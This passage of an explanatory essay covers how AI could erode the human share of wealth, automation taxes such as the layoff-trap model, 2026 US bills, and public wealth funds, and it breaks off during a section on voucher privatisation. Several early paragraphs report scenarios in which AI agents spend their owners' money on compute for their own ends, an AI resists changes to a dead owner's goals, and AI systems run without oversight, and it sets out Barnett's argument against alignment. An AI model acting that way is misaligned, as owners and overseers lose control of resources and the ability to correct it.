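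Competition between governments could weaken a ban on AI ownership. If Ohio forbids what Delaware allows, a founder can register in Delaware. Corporate taxes and fees bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and the official promoting the draft has mentioned the fees that AI-run companies would pay. The US Congress could overrule both states, and the chairman of a House committee has asked Delaware for documents and warned of possible federal legislation.

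Humans can also lose control of wealth they still own. Quinn describes an AI agent called Luna that manages a small shop in San Francisco, choosing the stock, setting prices and hiring staff. Luna has no legal claim to the shop's takings but decides how to spend some of them. Similarly, an agent with access to a user's bank account might buy extra computing for its own purposes. The human share falls only if nobody can find and stop such spending, because income that a human owner can still draw on counts as human income. A busy user with one agent might check its purchases every month, but a pension fund that owned ten thousand AI-run companies would have to rely on other AI systems to check them.

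The owner's death could make such a loss permanent. Barnett suggests that an AI system built to serve one billionaire might keep pursuing the billionaire's goals after the billionaire died, and resist anyone who tried to change them. Trammell and Patel note that families can already set up trusts that leave wealth to descendants without letting them spend it quickly. If an AI system managed such a trust and reinvested everything, the heirs might remain legal beneficiaries for centuries and never be able to use the money.

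Millidge proposes preventing independent AI populations from forming by not allowing AI systems to copy themselves, trade and support themselves without human oversight. He is fairly optimistic about this because companies have little reason to build agents that serve nobody. Some of his readers disagree, arguing that an agent is more useful to its owner if it can work towards a distant goal without supervision, so companies may develop this dangerous ability for commercial reasons.

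### Losing to AI systems or to other people

A law that stopped AI systems from owning anything would keep the human share of wealth at 100%, but it wouldn't help most humans if a few people owned the machines. Suppose one of the town's 20,000 residents bought every share in every local company. After full automation, humans would still receive the whole $8 billion a year in income, but all of it would go to this resident and none to the other 19,999.

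Trammell and Patel expect something close to this unless governments intervene. They measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. It is probably well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies, since the richest 1% own 54% of household-held shares and the poorer half own 1%. When wages no longer matter, income depends on what people own. Trammell and Patel suggest that the coefficient for income might then settle around 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

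Inequality would rise further if the rich continued to save more and earn better returns, partly through their access to private firms. Today new founders regularly displace old fortunes, but that would stop if AI systems did the founders' work for whoever already had capital. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to combine imported machinery with their own cheap labour. AI could offset some of this, for instance by making it easier to pool small savings and invest them in private firms.

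Alexander gives several reasons to doubt that this hierarchy would stay fixed. He thinks it fairly likely that democratic governments would intervene, because voters who tolerate billionaires as a source of growth may be less willing to tolerate immortal billionaires who no longer work. Fortunes may also shrink as families divide them among many children. Early savers could get rich from small investments. If returns were a thousandfold in the first year, someone who invested half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million by the second. That might create a different inequality, between people who were alive to invest at the start and everyone born later.

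A reader of Trammell and Patel's essay objected, citing Millidge, that AI systems rather than the heirs of today's rich would end up with the capital. The heirs could also get it first and then lose it to AI systems. If a few families owned nearly all the wealth and left AI systems to manage it, a failure of oversight in those families would be enough to end human control over most of the economy. If millions of households owned the wealth instead, many more people would have a reason to notice such a failure.

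### Whether a smaller share is a loss

Barnett accepts that the human share will probably become very small, but he doesn't think this has to be bad. He distinguishes violent disempowerment from peaceful disempowerment, in which humans lose most of their relative wealth and influence but keep their rights and aren't impoverished. Many aristocrats prospered during the Industrial Revolution even as their class declined, because most of the new wealth didn't come at their expense. Some invested in industry. Individual humans could likewise live better than ever even if AI systems largely ran the world.

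Barnett's moral argument is that a mind's freedoms shouldn't depend on whether it is biological or artificial. People are content for children to grow up, acquire property and become powerful, so he asks why they should refuse the same to an AI system with an equally sophisticated mind. He also imagines parents who engineer a child only to serve them and forcibly rewrite any other preference the child develops. Most people would find this horrifying, and Barnett thinks much work on AI alignment treats AI systems similarly.

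Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, reject the comparison with persons. They argue that an entity deserves human-like rights only if it has the right kind of consciousness, and that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious at all. Even if they were, the swarm-like way leading systems operate would make it hard to identify a person among them. Hoel and Aguirre also oppose giving AI systems corporate-style legal status, and want humans to remain in control. Their argument about consciousness is weaker against Barnett, who leans towards the view that moral worth depends on having meaningful preferences. By that standard, an AI system might count even if it felt no pleasure or pain.

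Copying poses a more practical problem for the comparison with children. A couple can raise a few children over twenty years, and each grows up among people who teach them how to live with others. A company could make a million copies of an AI system in an afternoon. If each copy could own property and receive the same public support as a citizen, whoever made the most copies could use up the public budget. Barnett's principle could still hold if the law limited the number of copies, but then some authority would have to decide which minds may exist.

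Other critics object that Barnett's tolerance is a human value. AI systems that held most of the wealth might not share it, and people who adjust their morals to welcome whoever takes over would have no grounds to object to any takeover. Barnett replies that advanced AI systems will probably have rich and varied goals rather than empty ones. He adds that systems with legal freedoms could pursue those goals peacefully, while systems treated as tools would have a reason to rebel. That is a reason to expect less violence, but it doesn't guarantee that humans with 1% of the world's wealth could still afford land, or that the owners of the other 99% would keep respecting their property.

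Barnett's conclusion applies only if none of this goes wrong. Even then, people who value a human-led future for its own sake would count the peaceful outcome as a loss. He favours extending freedoms to AI systems gradually, because people know far less about how AI systems will behave than about how children will. Gradual change leaves time to notice a mistake, but if AI systems had acquired most of the wealth by then, humans would have less power to reverse the change than they had when they agreed to it.

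## What Pigouvian taxes on automation can and cannot correct

If people can't rely on wages or property to preserve the human share, a government could try to change what competition rewards. A tax is an obvious tool because it applies to every competitor at once and doesn't depend on their restraint.

Economists justify such taxes by pointing to externalities, which are costs or benefits of an action that fall on others and that the actor doesn't take into account. Suppose the town's AI-run cannery earns $30 from its last tonne of fish, but the waste from that tonne does $40 of damage to fishing grounds downstream. The cannery processes the fish anyway, and the town ends up $10 poorer. A tax of $40 a tonne, equal to the harm at the margin, would stop the cannery from processing that tonne. This is called a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who set out the idea in 1920. It suits pollution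 and other physical damage best, and it is much less clear whether it also suits the loss of a job to a cheaper machine.

### When a loss through prices is a real loss

Suppose competition from AI cuts a dispatcher's wage from $25 to $20 an hour. Over a 40-hour week, the dispatcher loses $200 and the haulier saves $200. This is a pecuniary externality, an effect on others that works only through prices. The dispatcher may suffer badly, but the lower wage only transfers money from the dispatcher to the haulier. A tax equal to the dispatcher's loss would not account for the haulier's gain, and it might stop hauliers from using a system that does the work with fewer resources. In textbook markets, pecuniary externalities are therefore not inefficient and do not justify a corrective tax. Governments may still want to compensate the dispatcher for reasons of fairness.

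Most of the town residents' losses from competition are of this kind. A cheaper system undercuts the dispatchers, and the cannery outbids the builders for land by the river. Even the case of the two hauliers with their night supervisors is mixed. When one firm drops its supervisor, its rival loses 6, but only the part of that loss that comes from expensive mistakes is waste, and the profit figures don't show how large that part is.

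The economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that the textbook conclusion that price changes don't cause inefficiency depends on complete markets and good information. If people can't insure against every risk or borrow against their future income, price changes generally do cause inefficiency, and some combination of taxes and subsidies could make everyone better off.

For example, suppose the dispatcher needs a year to retrain, and no bank will lend against a future salary. To pay the rent, the dispatcher would give up $1.30 next year for one more dollar now, and the haulier would give up a dollar now for $1.05 next year. Both would gain if the haulier automated more slowly and the dispatcher paid for the delay next year, but the haulier cannot enforce that payment. A government could replace the missing loan by taxing automation now and later cutting hauliers' taxes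 with money from retrained dispatchers.

Greenwald and Stiglitz's result shows only that some intervention would help. Economists have to specify the market failure to work out which intervention to use and how large it should be.

### The layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models the problem as one of lost customers. Workers spend much of their pay on what firms sell, so a firm that lays off workers reduces demand for its rivals' products as well as its own. The firm considers only its own lost sales.

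The model has *N* identical firms, each of which decides what fraction of its tasks to automate. A task costs *w* if a worker does it and *c* if an AI system does, so the firm saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Each further task is harder to automate, and a friction *k* measures how quickly this extra cost rises. Workers spend a fraction *λ* of their income on the sector's products. Displaced workers recover a fraction *η* of their lost income through new jobs or benefits. Each automated task therefore removes demand worth

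*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*.

The firms share the sector's revenue equally, so a firm that automates a task keeps the full saving *s* but bears only *ℓ*/*N* of the lost demand. It goes on automating until the next task would no longer pay:

automation under competition = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) ÷ *k*.

If the firms chose together to maximise their joint profit, they would count the whole loss:

joint optimum = (*s* − *ℓ*) ÷ *k*.

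In one of the paper's examples, the wage is 1 per task and an AI system costs 0.3, so automating a task saves 0.7. Workers spend half their income in the sector and recover 30% of the income they lose when displaced, so each automated task also reduces demand in the sector by 0.5 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.35. There are seven firms, and each bears 0.05 of that loss. With the friction set to 1, firms automate 65% of tasks, though their joint profit would be highest at 35%.

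| | No automation | Joint optimum | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks automated | 0% | 35% | 65% |
| Change in profit per task | 0 | +0.061 | +0.016 |
| Workers' income per task | 1.00 | 0.755 | 0.545 |

Competition costs the firms almost three quarters of the profit they could have gained from automation, and it raises workers' loss of income from 24% to 45%. Even a firm that knows this in advance earns 0.045 more per task by automating 65% of its tasks than by stopping at 35%, whatever its rivals do. The hauliers with their night supervisors are in the same position. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give the example of the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

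The model supports the stronger claim that rivalry causes part of the loss. A monopolist, which bears all of the lost demand, automates 35% of tasks. Two firms automate 52.5%, seven automate 65%, and a very large number automate 70%. The increase depends on the number of firms, not the variety of AI systems, so seven firms that rented the same system from one developer would automate as much as seven firms with seven different systems.

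AI systems that are only slightly cheaper than people can do the most harm. Suppose every task is equally easy to automate and costs 1 when a person does it and 0.8 when an AI system does. A firm saves 0.2 on each task it automates and loses only 0.05 in sales from the resulting fall in demand, so all seven firms automate everything. Together, their automation costs each firm 0.35 in sales for every 0.2 it saves, so each would have been better off if none had automated.

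More productive AI doesn't solve the problem in this model. If an AI system also produces more per task than a worker, each firm hopes to take customers from its rivals by automating further. When all firms do so, these gains cancel out, but the extra automation remains.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas don't claim that this is already happening. Cheaper technology normally raises profits, so falling profits during mass layoffs would be the sign of this effect. They acknowledge that displacement hasn't yet reached the scale or speed at which the effect would show.

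### Six remedies in the model

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six policies against this gap and conclude that only a tax on automation closes it. The table applies their formulas to the seven-firm example.

| Policy | Firms automate | Joint optimum | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Retraining that doubles recovered income to 60% | 67% | 50% | 17 |
| Universal basic income | 65% | 35% | 30 |
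| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Workers receive all profits | 61% | 35% | 26 |
| Agreement among six of the seven firms | 40% (members) | 35% | 5 |
| Tax of 0.30 per automated task | 35% | 35% | 0 |

Retraining narrows the gap between actual automation and the joint optimum, almost entirely by raising the optimum. Firms also automate slightly more, because layoffs now reduce their sales by less. If displaced workers recovered all their income, the gap would disappear. If they moved to better-paid jobs, layoffs would increase demand and firms would automate too little, so the right policy would be to subsidize automation.

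A universal basic income raises people's living standards, but it adds the same amount to spending whatever a firm does, so it doesn't affect how much the firm automates. If new firms can enter the market, the extra spending may attract them, which would widen the gap. A tax on profits doesn't change the firm's choice either, because a firm that keeps only 60% of its profit still earns the most by choosing the level of automation that maximises profit before tax.

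If firms gave workers all their profits, workers would spend half of this money in the sector. Each firm would then bear more of the lost demand, but the gap would shrink only from 0.30 to about 0.26. Firms also wouldn't share profits voluntarily. If one of the seven firms gave its workers a dollar, they would spend 50 cents of it in the sector, and the firm would get back a seventh of that, or about 7 cents, in sales.

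An agreement among firms closes the gap only if every firm joins and keeps to it. If six of seven firms join, the seventh still automates 65% of its tasks and benefits from the others' restraint. Members can also cheat, because firms can't easily see how much work their rivals have automated. AI advocates that bargain for individual workers might win severance pay, which would replace some lost spending. But most of the harm falls on rival firms, which take no part in those negotiations.

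A tax works by changing the profit from each automated task. The right rate is the part of the lost demand that falls on rivals, *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*), which is 0.35 × 6/7 = 0.30 in the example. This tax reduces the saving from automating a task from 0.7 to 0.4, and firms stop after automating 35% of tasks. Even a badly calibrated tax would help, since the loss grows with the square of the gap from the right rate. A tax of 0.15, half the right rate, would recover three quarters of the lost profit.

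Whether everybody gains from the tax depends on what the government does with the revenue. At 35% automation, firms pay 0.105 per task. If the government refunds this in equal amounts, each firm gains the full 0.061 of the joint optimum. If it keeps the money, firms end up 0.044 worse off than if nobody had automated. If it gives the money to workers, who spend half of it in the sector, firms gain about 0.009, less than the 0.016 they gain under competition without a tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would prefer to spend the revenue on displaced workers, partly because successful retraining would reduce the tax needed in later years. Firms would then have a reason to oppose the tax, even though it corrects their own mistake, because they would gain more without it.

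A subsidy for leaving tasks to workers would limit automation as much as the tax does. If the government paid firms 0.30 for each such task, the saving from automating a task would again fall to 0.4, and firms would again stop after automating 35% of tasks. The subsidy would cost the government an average of 0.195 per task, counting automated tasks, whereas the tax raises money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas didn't include such a subsidy among their six policies.

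### Is the demand really lost?

Counting the rivals' losses as waste is a problem. In the basic model, every firm produces the same amount however much it automates, so when spending falls, the price falls until customers buy everything on offer. Rivals lose revenue, but customers get the same goods for less money. The harm to rivals is therefore itself a pecuniary externality. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas measure profits and wages in money, and acknowledge that this understates consumers' gains when AI raises output.

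The case for the tax then depends on what happens to displaced workers. If they could soon earn as much elsewhere, there would be no lost demand to correct, but if they remain idle, the economy loses the work they could have done. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that these workers recover only 30% of their income, without explaining why other employers don't hire them at a lower wage. In an extension, they find that falling wages narrow the gap without closing it, because lower wages make automation less attractive but also leave workers with less to spend.

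The model also treats the sector as closed, and in its basic version owners spend nothing there. If owners spent half their profits on the sector's products, firms would automate 61% of tasks instead of 65%, and if they spent 90%, firms would automate 48%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at one sector understates the danger, because layoffs in one industry also reduce sales in others. But looking at one sector could equally overstate the danger, because profits that owners don't spend on the sector's products may pay for data centres and power stations, whose builders earn wages.

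### A slump or a boom

Whether money saved by owners returns as spending depends heavily on interest rates. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) studies this in a model of a whole economy with investment and a central bank. In the model, workers spend everything they earn. The richest 10% own all the capital and save a growing fraction of their income as they get richer. In the main example, AI raises the share of tasks done by machines from 40% to 43%. The wage share falls from 60% to 57%, while the amount the economy could produce eventually rises by 10%.

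If the central bank keeps the real interest rate fixed, the economy falls into a slump. Income moves from workers to owners, who spend less of it, and firms that expect weak sales don't invest. Output ends up about 7% lower than before (0.40 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 0.93). Workers also receive a smaller share of output, so their income falls by about 12%. Fornaro and Wolf attribute the slump to the same externality that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe.

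If the central bank instead adjusts interest rates to keep everyone employed, the same technology produces a boom. At first, investment rises and workers' consumption drops. As firms build more capital, workers' consumption recovers and ends up about 4.5% higher than at the start (1.10 × 0.57 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 1.045). Workers end up richer but with a smaller share of output, which is a mild form of relative disempowerment.

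The extra spending in the layoff model is a fixed amount, so it doesn't change a firm's decision. But if a central bank reliably replaces whatever spending is lost, a firm's layoffs no longer reduce its rivals' sales. *ℓ* is then effectively zero, and an automation tax has nothing to correct. In the example with seven firms, the joint optimum rises to 70% automation, which is exactly what competition produces.

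Central banks may not manage this, for two reasons that Fornaro and Wolf describe. In the early years, firms need fewer workers for any given output, so wages have to fall relative to prices to keep everyone employed. Employers rarely cut wages in money terms, so prices have to rise instead. The central bank must then choose between higher inflation and higher unemployment, even though productivity is growing quickly. Later, after the investment boom ends, workers' weak spending lowers the interest rate needed for full employment. If that rate falls below zero, the central bank can't cut far enough, and the slump returns.

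Fornaro and Wolf therefore recommend employment subsidies or cuts in labour taxes. A subsidy restrains inflation by lowering the cost of employing people, and supports spending by raising workers' income. Timing matters because a subsidy can crowd out investment when the economy is already at full employment.

In their model, the wage share equals the share of tasks done by people divided by the fraction of wages that employers, rather than the government, pay. If people do 57% of tasks and the government pays 5% of wages from a tax on owners, the wage share returns to 0.57 ÷ 0.95 = 60%. But the subsidy has to grow as automation advances. If people did only 10% of tasks, holding the wage share at 60% would require the government to tax owners enough to pay 83% of all wages, or half of the economy's output. The formula assumes that the subsidy doesn't change which tasks firms automate, which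 is hard to believe for a subsidy that large.

Fornaro and Wolf stress that they aren't predicting a slump. Their example involves only a small increase in automation, and they leave out the possibility that AI speeds up scientific discovery, which could make firms and owners more willing to spend. Judging by the two models, an automation tax seems most useful as a fallback when the central bank can't restore spending and the government won't.

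### Other reasons to tax robots

Economists had found other reasons for taxing automation before the layoff model, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare them with their own. *Inefficient Automation* (Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, 2025) considers displaced workers who can't borrow while they move to new jobs, like the dispatcher who couldn't get a loan. Firms ignore the hardship this causes, and the problem arises even if there is only one firm. In the layoff model, by contrast, a single firm makes no mistake, and a tax would be worthwhile even to a government that cared only about profits.

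*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, 2022) argues for taxing robots because changing occupation is difficult. People who trained for routine work before robots arrived can't easily switch, whereas young people can choose their occupation knowing what robots can do. The best tax on robots therefore falls to zero as the older workers retire. This reasoning is persuasive for industrial robots, but it depends on young people being able to choose occupations that won't be automated, which they can't do if AI systems will soon be able to do every job.

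Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning (2023), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, base their case for taxing robots on distribution. If a government could identify everyone who lost from a new technology and compensate them directly, it would not need to slow the technology down. Real tax systems can't do this precisely, since a displaced dispatcher and a part-time student may have the same income. A tax on robots can help the losers indirectly by supporting the wages of people who compete with robots. This argument applies even to purely pecuniary losses. But the size of the tax depends on who the government thinks should have the money, so a government that cares less about the dispatcher than about the haulier's customers would set a lower tax.

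These economists disagree about what goes wrong, so they would tax different things for different lengths of time. If the problem is that displaced workers can't borrow, the government could lend to them directly. If the problem is weak spending, the central bank might solve it. Distribution is the most lasting reason for a tax, because the problem remains after workers retrain or retire, but governments also have the most other ways to address it.

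### Taxes proposed by late 2026

Members of the US Congress have begun to propose taxes that partly serve these purposes. The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), introduced in the House on 6 August, would tax large AI companies and spend the money on public jobs. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that a company would pay 2% of the value of its tokens (the small units of data that AI models process) or 3% of its revenue from AI services, whichever is greater. The rates would rise if unemployment exceeded 5%. The House referred the bill to two committees, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

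The bill also has a corrective aim. In *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), Rep. Greg Casar's office describes the tax as a way to help cancel out the tax break that companies get when they automate a job. There is a good argument for this that doesn't depend on a theory of lost demand. Suppose an hour of a dispatcher's work costs a haulier $25 in wages and $5 in taxes, while an AI system costs $28 and is untaxed. The haulier automates to save $2, although the AI system uses $3 more of real resources. Taxing both equally would correct this mistake, but if the AI system's cost fell to $10, the haulier would automate under either tax system.

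The proposed rates are far below what the layoff model would require. In the seven-firm example, the corrective tax is 0.30 per task, as much as the AI system costs. If AI developers passed on the full amount of a 3% tax, the cost per task would rise from 0.300 to 0.309, and firms would automate 64% of tasks instead of 65%. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has said his company would pay a 10% tax on token use, but even that would reduce automation only to 62%.

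A percentage tax also shrinks as AI gets cheaper. If the cost per task fell to 0.03, a 3% tax would add less than 0.001. Each layoff would still reduce demand by as much as before, so the corrective tax would still be 0.30, or ten times the AI system's cost per task. A government that wanted to correct the externality would need to charge a fixed amount for each automated task.

Such a charge is hard to define. A token tax falls equally on a system that replaces a dispatcher and one that helps a nurse read a scan. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the bill would tax a company that deploys one only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. This is closer to taxing displacement, but officials would have to judge why a company employs fewer people.

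*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists four taxes on employers rather than AI companies: a robot tax, a layoff tax, a surcharge for displaced workers and equal taxation of labour and capital. MultiState's *How States Are Protecting Workers from AI Job Displacement with New Legislation* describes a New York bill that would charge companies for each employee they replaced. Such a tax is easier to connect to a particular loss than a tax on AI companies. But a new haulage firm that had never employed a dispatcher would have nobody to replace, so it would pay nothing while its older rival paid for every layoff. The tax could then speed up the replacement of firms that employ people by firms that never did.

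Other economists think governments should tax almost the opposite activities. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, in an article for Brookings, argue that a good AI tax would distinguish services people consume from capital that firms use in production. Under a similar proposal described by TaxProf Blog, someone who uses ChatGPT to write a love letter would pay the tax, but someone who uses it for an advertising campaign wouldn't. The reason is that taxing firms' inputs makes them produce less efficiently, whereas a government can let firms choose the best method and tax their profits. This is sound advice if automation has no external cost, but if layoffs do lasting damage to others, the tax exempts the uses that cause it.

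Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, argue against committing to either view in advance. Even the heads of the leading AI companies disagree about whether their products will replace workers or make them more productive, and Choi and Connell show that any fixed policy is fragile under this uncertainty. In the layoff model, for example, the right policy changes from a tax to a subsidy if displaced workers find better jobs. Linking the rate to unemployment, as the House bill does, is one way to adapt, but a rough one. Unemployment can rise for reasons unrelated to AI, so an ordinary recession would trigger a higher tax on AI. Unemployment can also stay low while people move into worse jobs.

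Opponents doubt that a tax is worthwhile. Reason (2025) points out that nobody taxed the cotton gin, and argues that a robot tax might save a vulnerable worker's job in the short term but would do harm over time. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that workers can gain from a growing economy even if capital's share grows faster, and that it matters little who gets richer faster if everyone is getting richer. That is a reasonable view of living standards in an economy like today's, but it leaves out what happens when people with a shrinking share of income compete with much richer buyers for land or for influence over governments.

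### What an ideal tax would leave to humans

The human role in the economy could still shrink under a Pigouvian tax even if the government measured everything correctly. Suppose AI systems become free to run and there are very many firms, with everything else in the example unchanged. Without a tax, competition then leads to 100% automation. The lost demand is still 0.35 per task, so the joint optimum is (1 − 0.35) ÷ 1 = 65%. The ideal tax would leave 35% of tasks to people, whose income would be about 55% of its level before automation. Competition among seven firms produced the same 65% automation without any tax when AI systems cost 0.3.

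If automation also became easier, the tax would save no jobs. With a friction of 0.5 instead of 1, the joint optimum is full automation, which firms would also choose separately. Workers would have only the 30% of their income that new jobs or benefits replaced. The tax corrects the difference between what firms do separately and what they would do together, so it cannot protect jobs when AI is good enough that firms would replace everyone either way.

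A government could set a higher tax because it valued workers' income for its own sake. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas provide a formula for this case. In the original example, a government that gave workers' income a quarter of the weight it gave profits would aim for 17.5% automation instead of 35%, and one that gave it half the weight would allow none. Small differences in values therefore lead to very different taxes, and economists can't settle those differences in values by measuring lost demand more accurately.

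Because humans own every firm in the model, the human share of income stays at 100%. If AI-run firms kept profits that no human could draw on, a tax designed to maximise joint profit would have the wrong goal, because those profits would still count towards the total.

Such firms might also spend as much on the sector's products as the displaced workers used to. Automation would then destroy no demand, and the corrective tax would be zero, even though workers would have lost just as much income. Correcting the externality in the layoff model therefore protects people only as long as firms need them as customers. In Critch's stories, automated firms trade mainly with each other and no longer have that need.

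A Pigouvian tax on automation would not affect humans' losses in asset markets. When an AI-run food company outbids every human buyer for a cannery, the purchase itself automates no task. Taxing the purchase would need a different justification, such as a judgement that residents ought to own local firms.

A high enough tax could hold up workers' income. If AI systems cost nothing to run, keeping that income at 90% of its original level would require stopping automation at about 14% of tasks. This would take a tax of about 86% of a worker's wage on each automated task, which would give firms a strong reason to move to a country without the tax.

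## Collective human ownership of AI firms

Under collective ownership, a group holds productive assets in common and every member has a claim on the proceeds. Residents who already own the cannery together can refuse to sell it to the AI-run food company, whereas an automation tax would not stop the purchase. The usual form is a public wealth fund, a pool of company shares and other assets that a government or trust holds for all citizens.

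Four choices define such a fund: what it owns, whether citizens can sell their part, who votes the shares and how much it pays out each year. Suppose the town sets up a fund that owns half of the cannery, the bank and both haulage firms. If residents can sell their parts, the food company can buy them one by one. If the mayor votes the shares, residents control the cannery only to the extent that they control the mayor. And if the fund pays out everything it earns, it can't buy shares in companies that open next year.

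### The American proposals of 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed a public wealth fund as one of several ideas it called "intentionally early and exploratory". In passages that Futurism quotes, it suggests that the fund could invest in both AI companies and firms that adopt AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. Policymakers and AI companies would work out together where the initial money comes from.

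By June, the discussion had turned to donated shares. Axios' *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants "could be a beautiful thing"* reports that industry supporters had talked about stakes of 1% to 5%, and that President Trump liked the idea of making the public a partner in the companies. In July, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) put OpenAI's stake at 5%. Dmytro Syzov (2026), relaying a *Financial Times* report, adds that other AI companies would give similar stakes, that talks were preliminary and that Congress would probably have to approve. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) gives OpenAI's valuation as $850 billion. At that valuation, 5% would be worth $42.5 billion, or $125 for each of about 340 million Americans.

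The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June, would take far more. It covers companies with over $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centres, computing hardware, large AI models or advanced robots. Each company would have to issue new shares to the fund until the fund held half of its stock. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, so a founder's 20% stake would fall to 10%. The bill applies this to every class of share, so founders whose shares carry extra votes would also lose half their voting power.

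Seven commissioners, no more than four of them from one party, would run the fund. The president would nominate them from lists that congressional leaders draw up and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commissioners would place representatives on company boards to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even where this conflicts with the company's financial interests. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, estimates that paying out 5% a year could give everyone in America more than $1,000.

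Sanders cites Norway as a model. Norway's fund grew out of oil revenue and is now worth more than $2 trillion, or over $350,000 for each Norwegian. Its managers invest only outside the country.

| | OpenAI's proposals | Sanders bill | Norway's fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the fund owns | AI companies and firms that adopt AI; later reports mention 1% to 5% of AI companies | 50% of large AI companies | Small stakes in thousands of foreign companies, plus bonds and property |
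| Can citizens sell their part? | Undecided, though the April paper speaks of paying out returns | No | No |
| Who votes the shares | Undecided | Seven commissioners | The central bank's investment arm |
| Annual payout | Undecided | 5% of the fund's value | About 3%, to the state budget |

According to *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (Gioino, 2026), the Cato Institute objects to the comparison with Norway on the grounds that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources the government already owned, whereas Sanders would force private companies to hand over shares. The bill's answer is that AI is a public resource like oil because it draws its value from humanity's books, songs, code and conversations. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, calls the plan confiscation, and the Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge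 it in court as unconstitutional.

Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. Roll Call (2026) had judged the Sanders bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and Sanders didn't expect it to pass either, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders' AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI* (2026). *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that Democrats then won both houses in the November elections. They take control in January 2027. The bill lapses when the new Congress meets, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it, and Trump could veto it. A small donated stake probably has better prospects, since Trump has spoken warmly of one.

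Sanders has since proposed stricter measures. His September bill would ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of the most advanced systems (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). A pause would probably lower the value of the companies whose shares the fund would hold.

### How much a fund can pay out

A new fund doesn't raise the human share, because humans already own almost all of the companies. It spreads existing human wealth among more people. To slow the erosion, it must also hold on to its part of total wealth while that wealth grows. With continuous growth,

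fund's share after *t* years = initial share × *e*^((*r* − *p* − *g*)*t*),

where *r* is the fund's annual return, *p* the fraction it pays out and *g* the growth rate of total wealth. The share holds steady or rises only if *p* is no more than *r* − *g*. If the fund earns 7% and total wealth grows by 5%, it can safely pay out 2%. At a payout of 5%, the fund still grows by 2% a year, but its share of total wealth halves in about 23 years.

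The table applies this to a $7 trillion fund for 340 million people.

| Payout rate | First payment per person | Fund's growth per year | Fund's share of total wealth after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $410 | 5% | Same as at the start |
| 3% | $620 | 4% | 61% of its initial level |
| 5% | $1,030 | 2% | 22% of its initial level |
| 7% | $1,440 | 0% | 8% of its initial level |

Voters might not choose the 2% payout. Its annual payment starts at less than half that of a 5% payout and takes about 30 years to catch up, so a 60-year-old has little reason to vote for it.

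The safe payout also depends on how much other owners spend. If all income comes from wealth, total wealth grows by whatever owners don't spend, so a 7% return and 5% growth mean that owners spend an average of 2% of their wealth a year. The fund keeps its share of total wealth if it spends no more than that average percentage. If AI-run firms came to hold much of the wealth and reinvested everything, the average would fall. At 0.5%, the safe payment from the $7 trillion fund would be about $100 per person.

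The rule could be less severe if citizens reinvest their payments, which keeps the money in human hands, but people who need it for rent can't do this. AI companies might also return much more than 7%, in which case a 5% payout could be safe for years. A fixed rate is a poor fit for such uncertainty. OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* suggests dividend formulas that adapt to circumstances, and one candidate is to pay out the fund's average return minus the growth of total wealth. Norway's guideline of about 3% instead matches the return the government expects after inflation, which preserves the fund's purchasing power but lets its share of a growing world economy shrink.

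Under the Sanders bill, no payout may require the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come mainly from company dividends. Other shareholders would receive the same amount per share as the fund, so to supply $350 billion a year to a fund that owned half of them, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion. The fund would keep its 50% of each company, but companies that paid out so much would have less to invest than competitors outside the scheme and could fall behind them.

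### When citizens can sell

Trump's remark that "pieces could be given to the American public" could also describe a different scheme, in which each citizen receives shares to keep or sell. Russia and Czechoslovakia did something similar after communism, when they used vouchers to privatize state companies.

From October 1992, the Russian government gave almost every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles, to exchange for company shares. People could also sell their vouchers for cash immediately, and many sold cheaply while inflation was destroying their savings and few could judge what a share in a factory might be worth. Company managers and outside investors bought large numbers of the vouchers.

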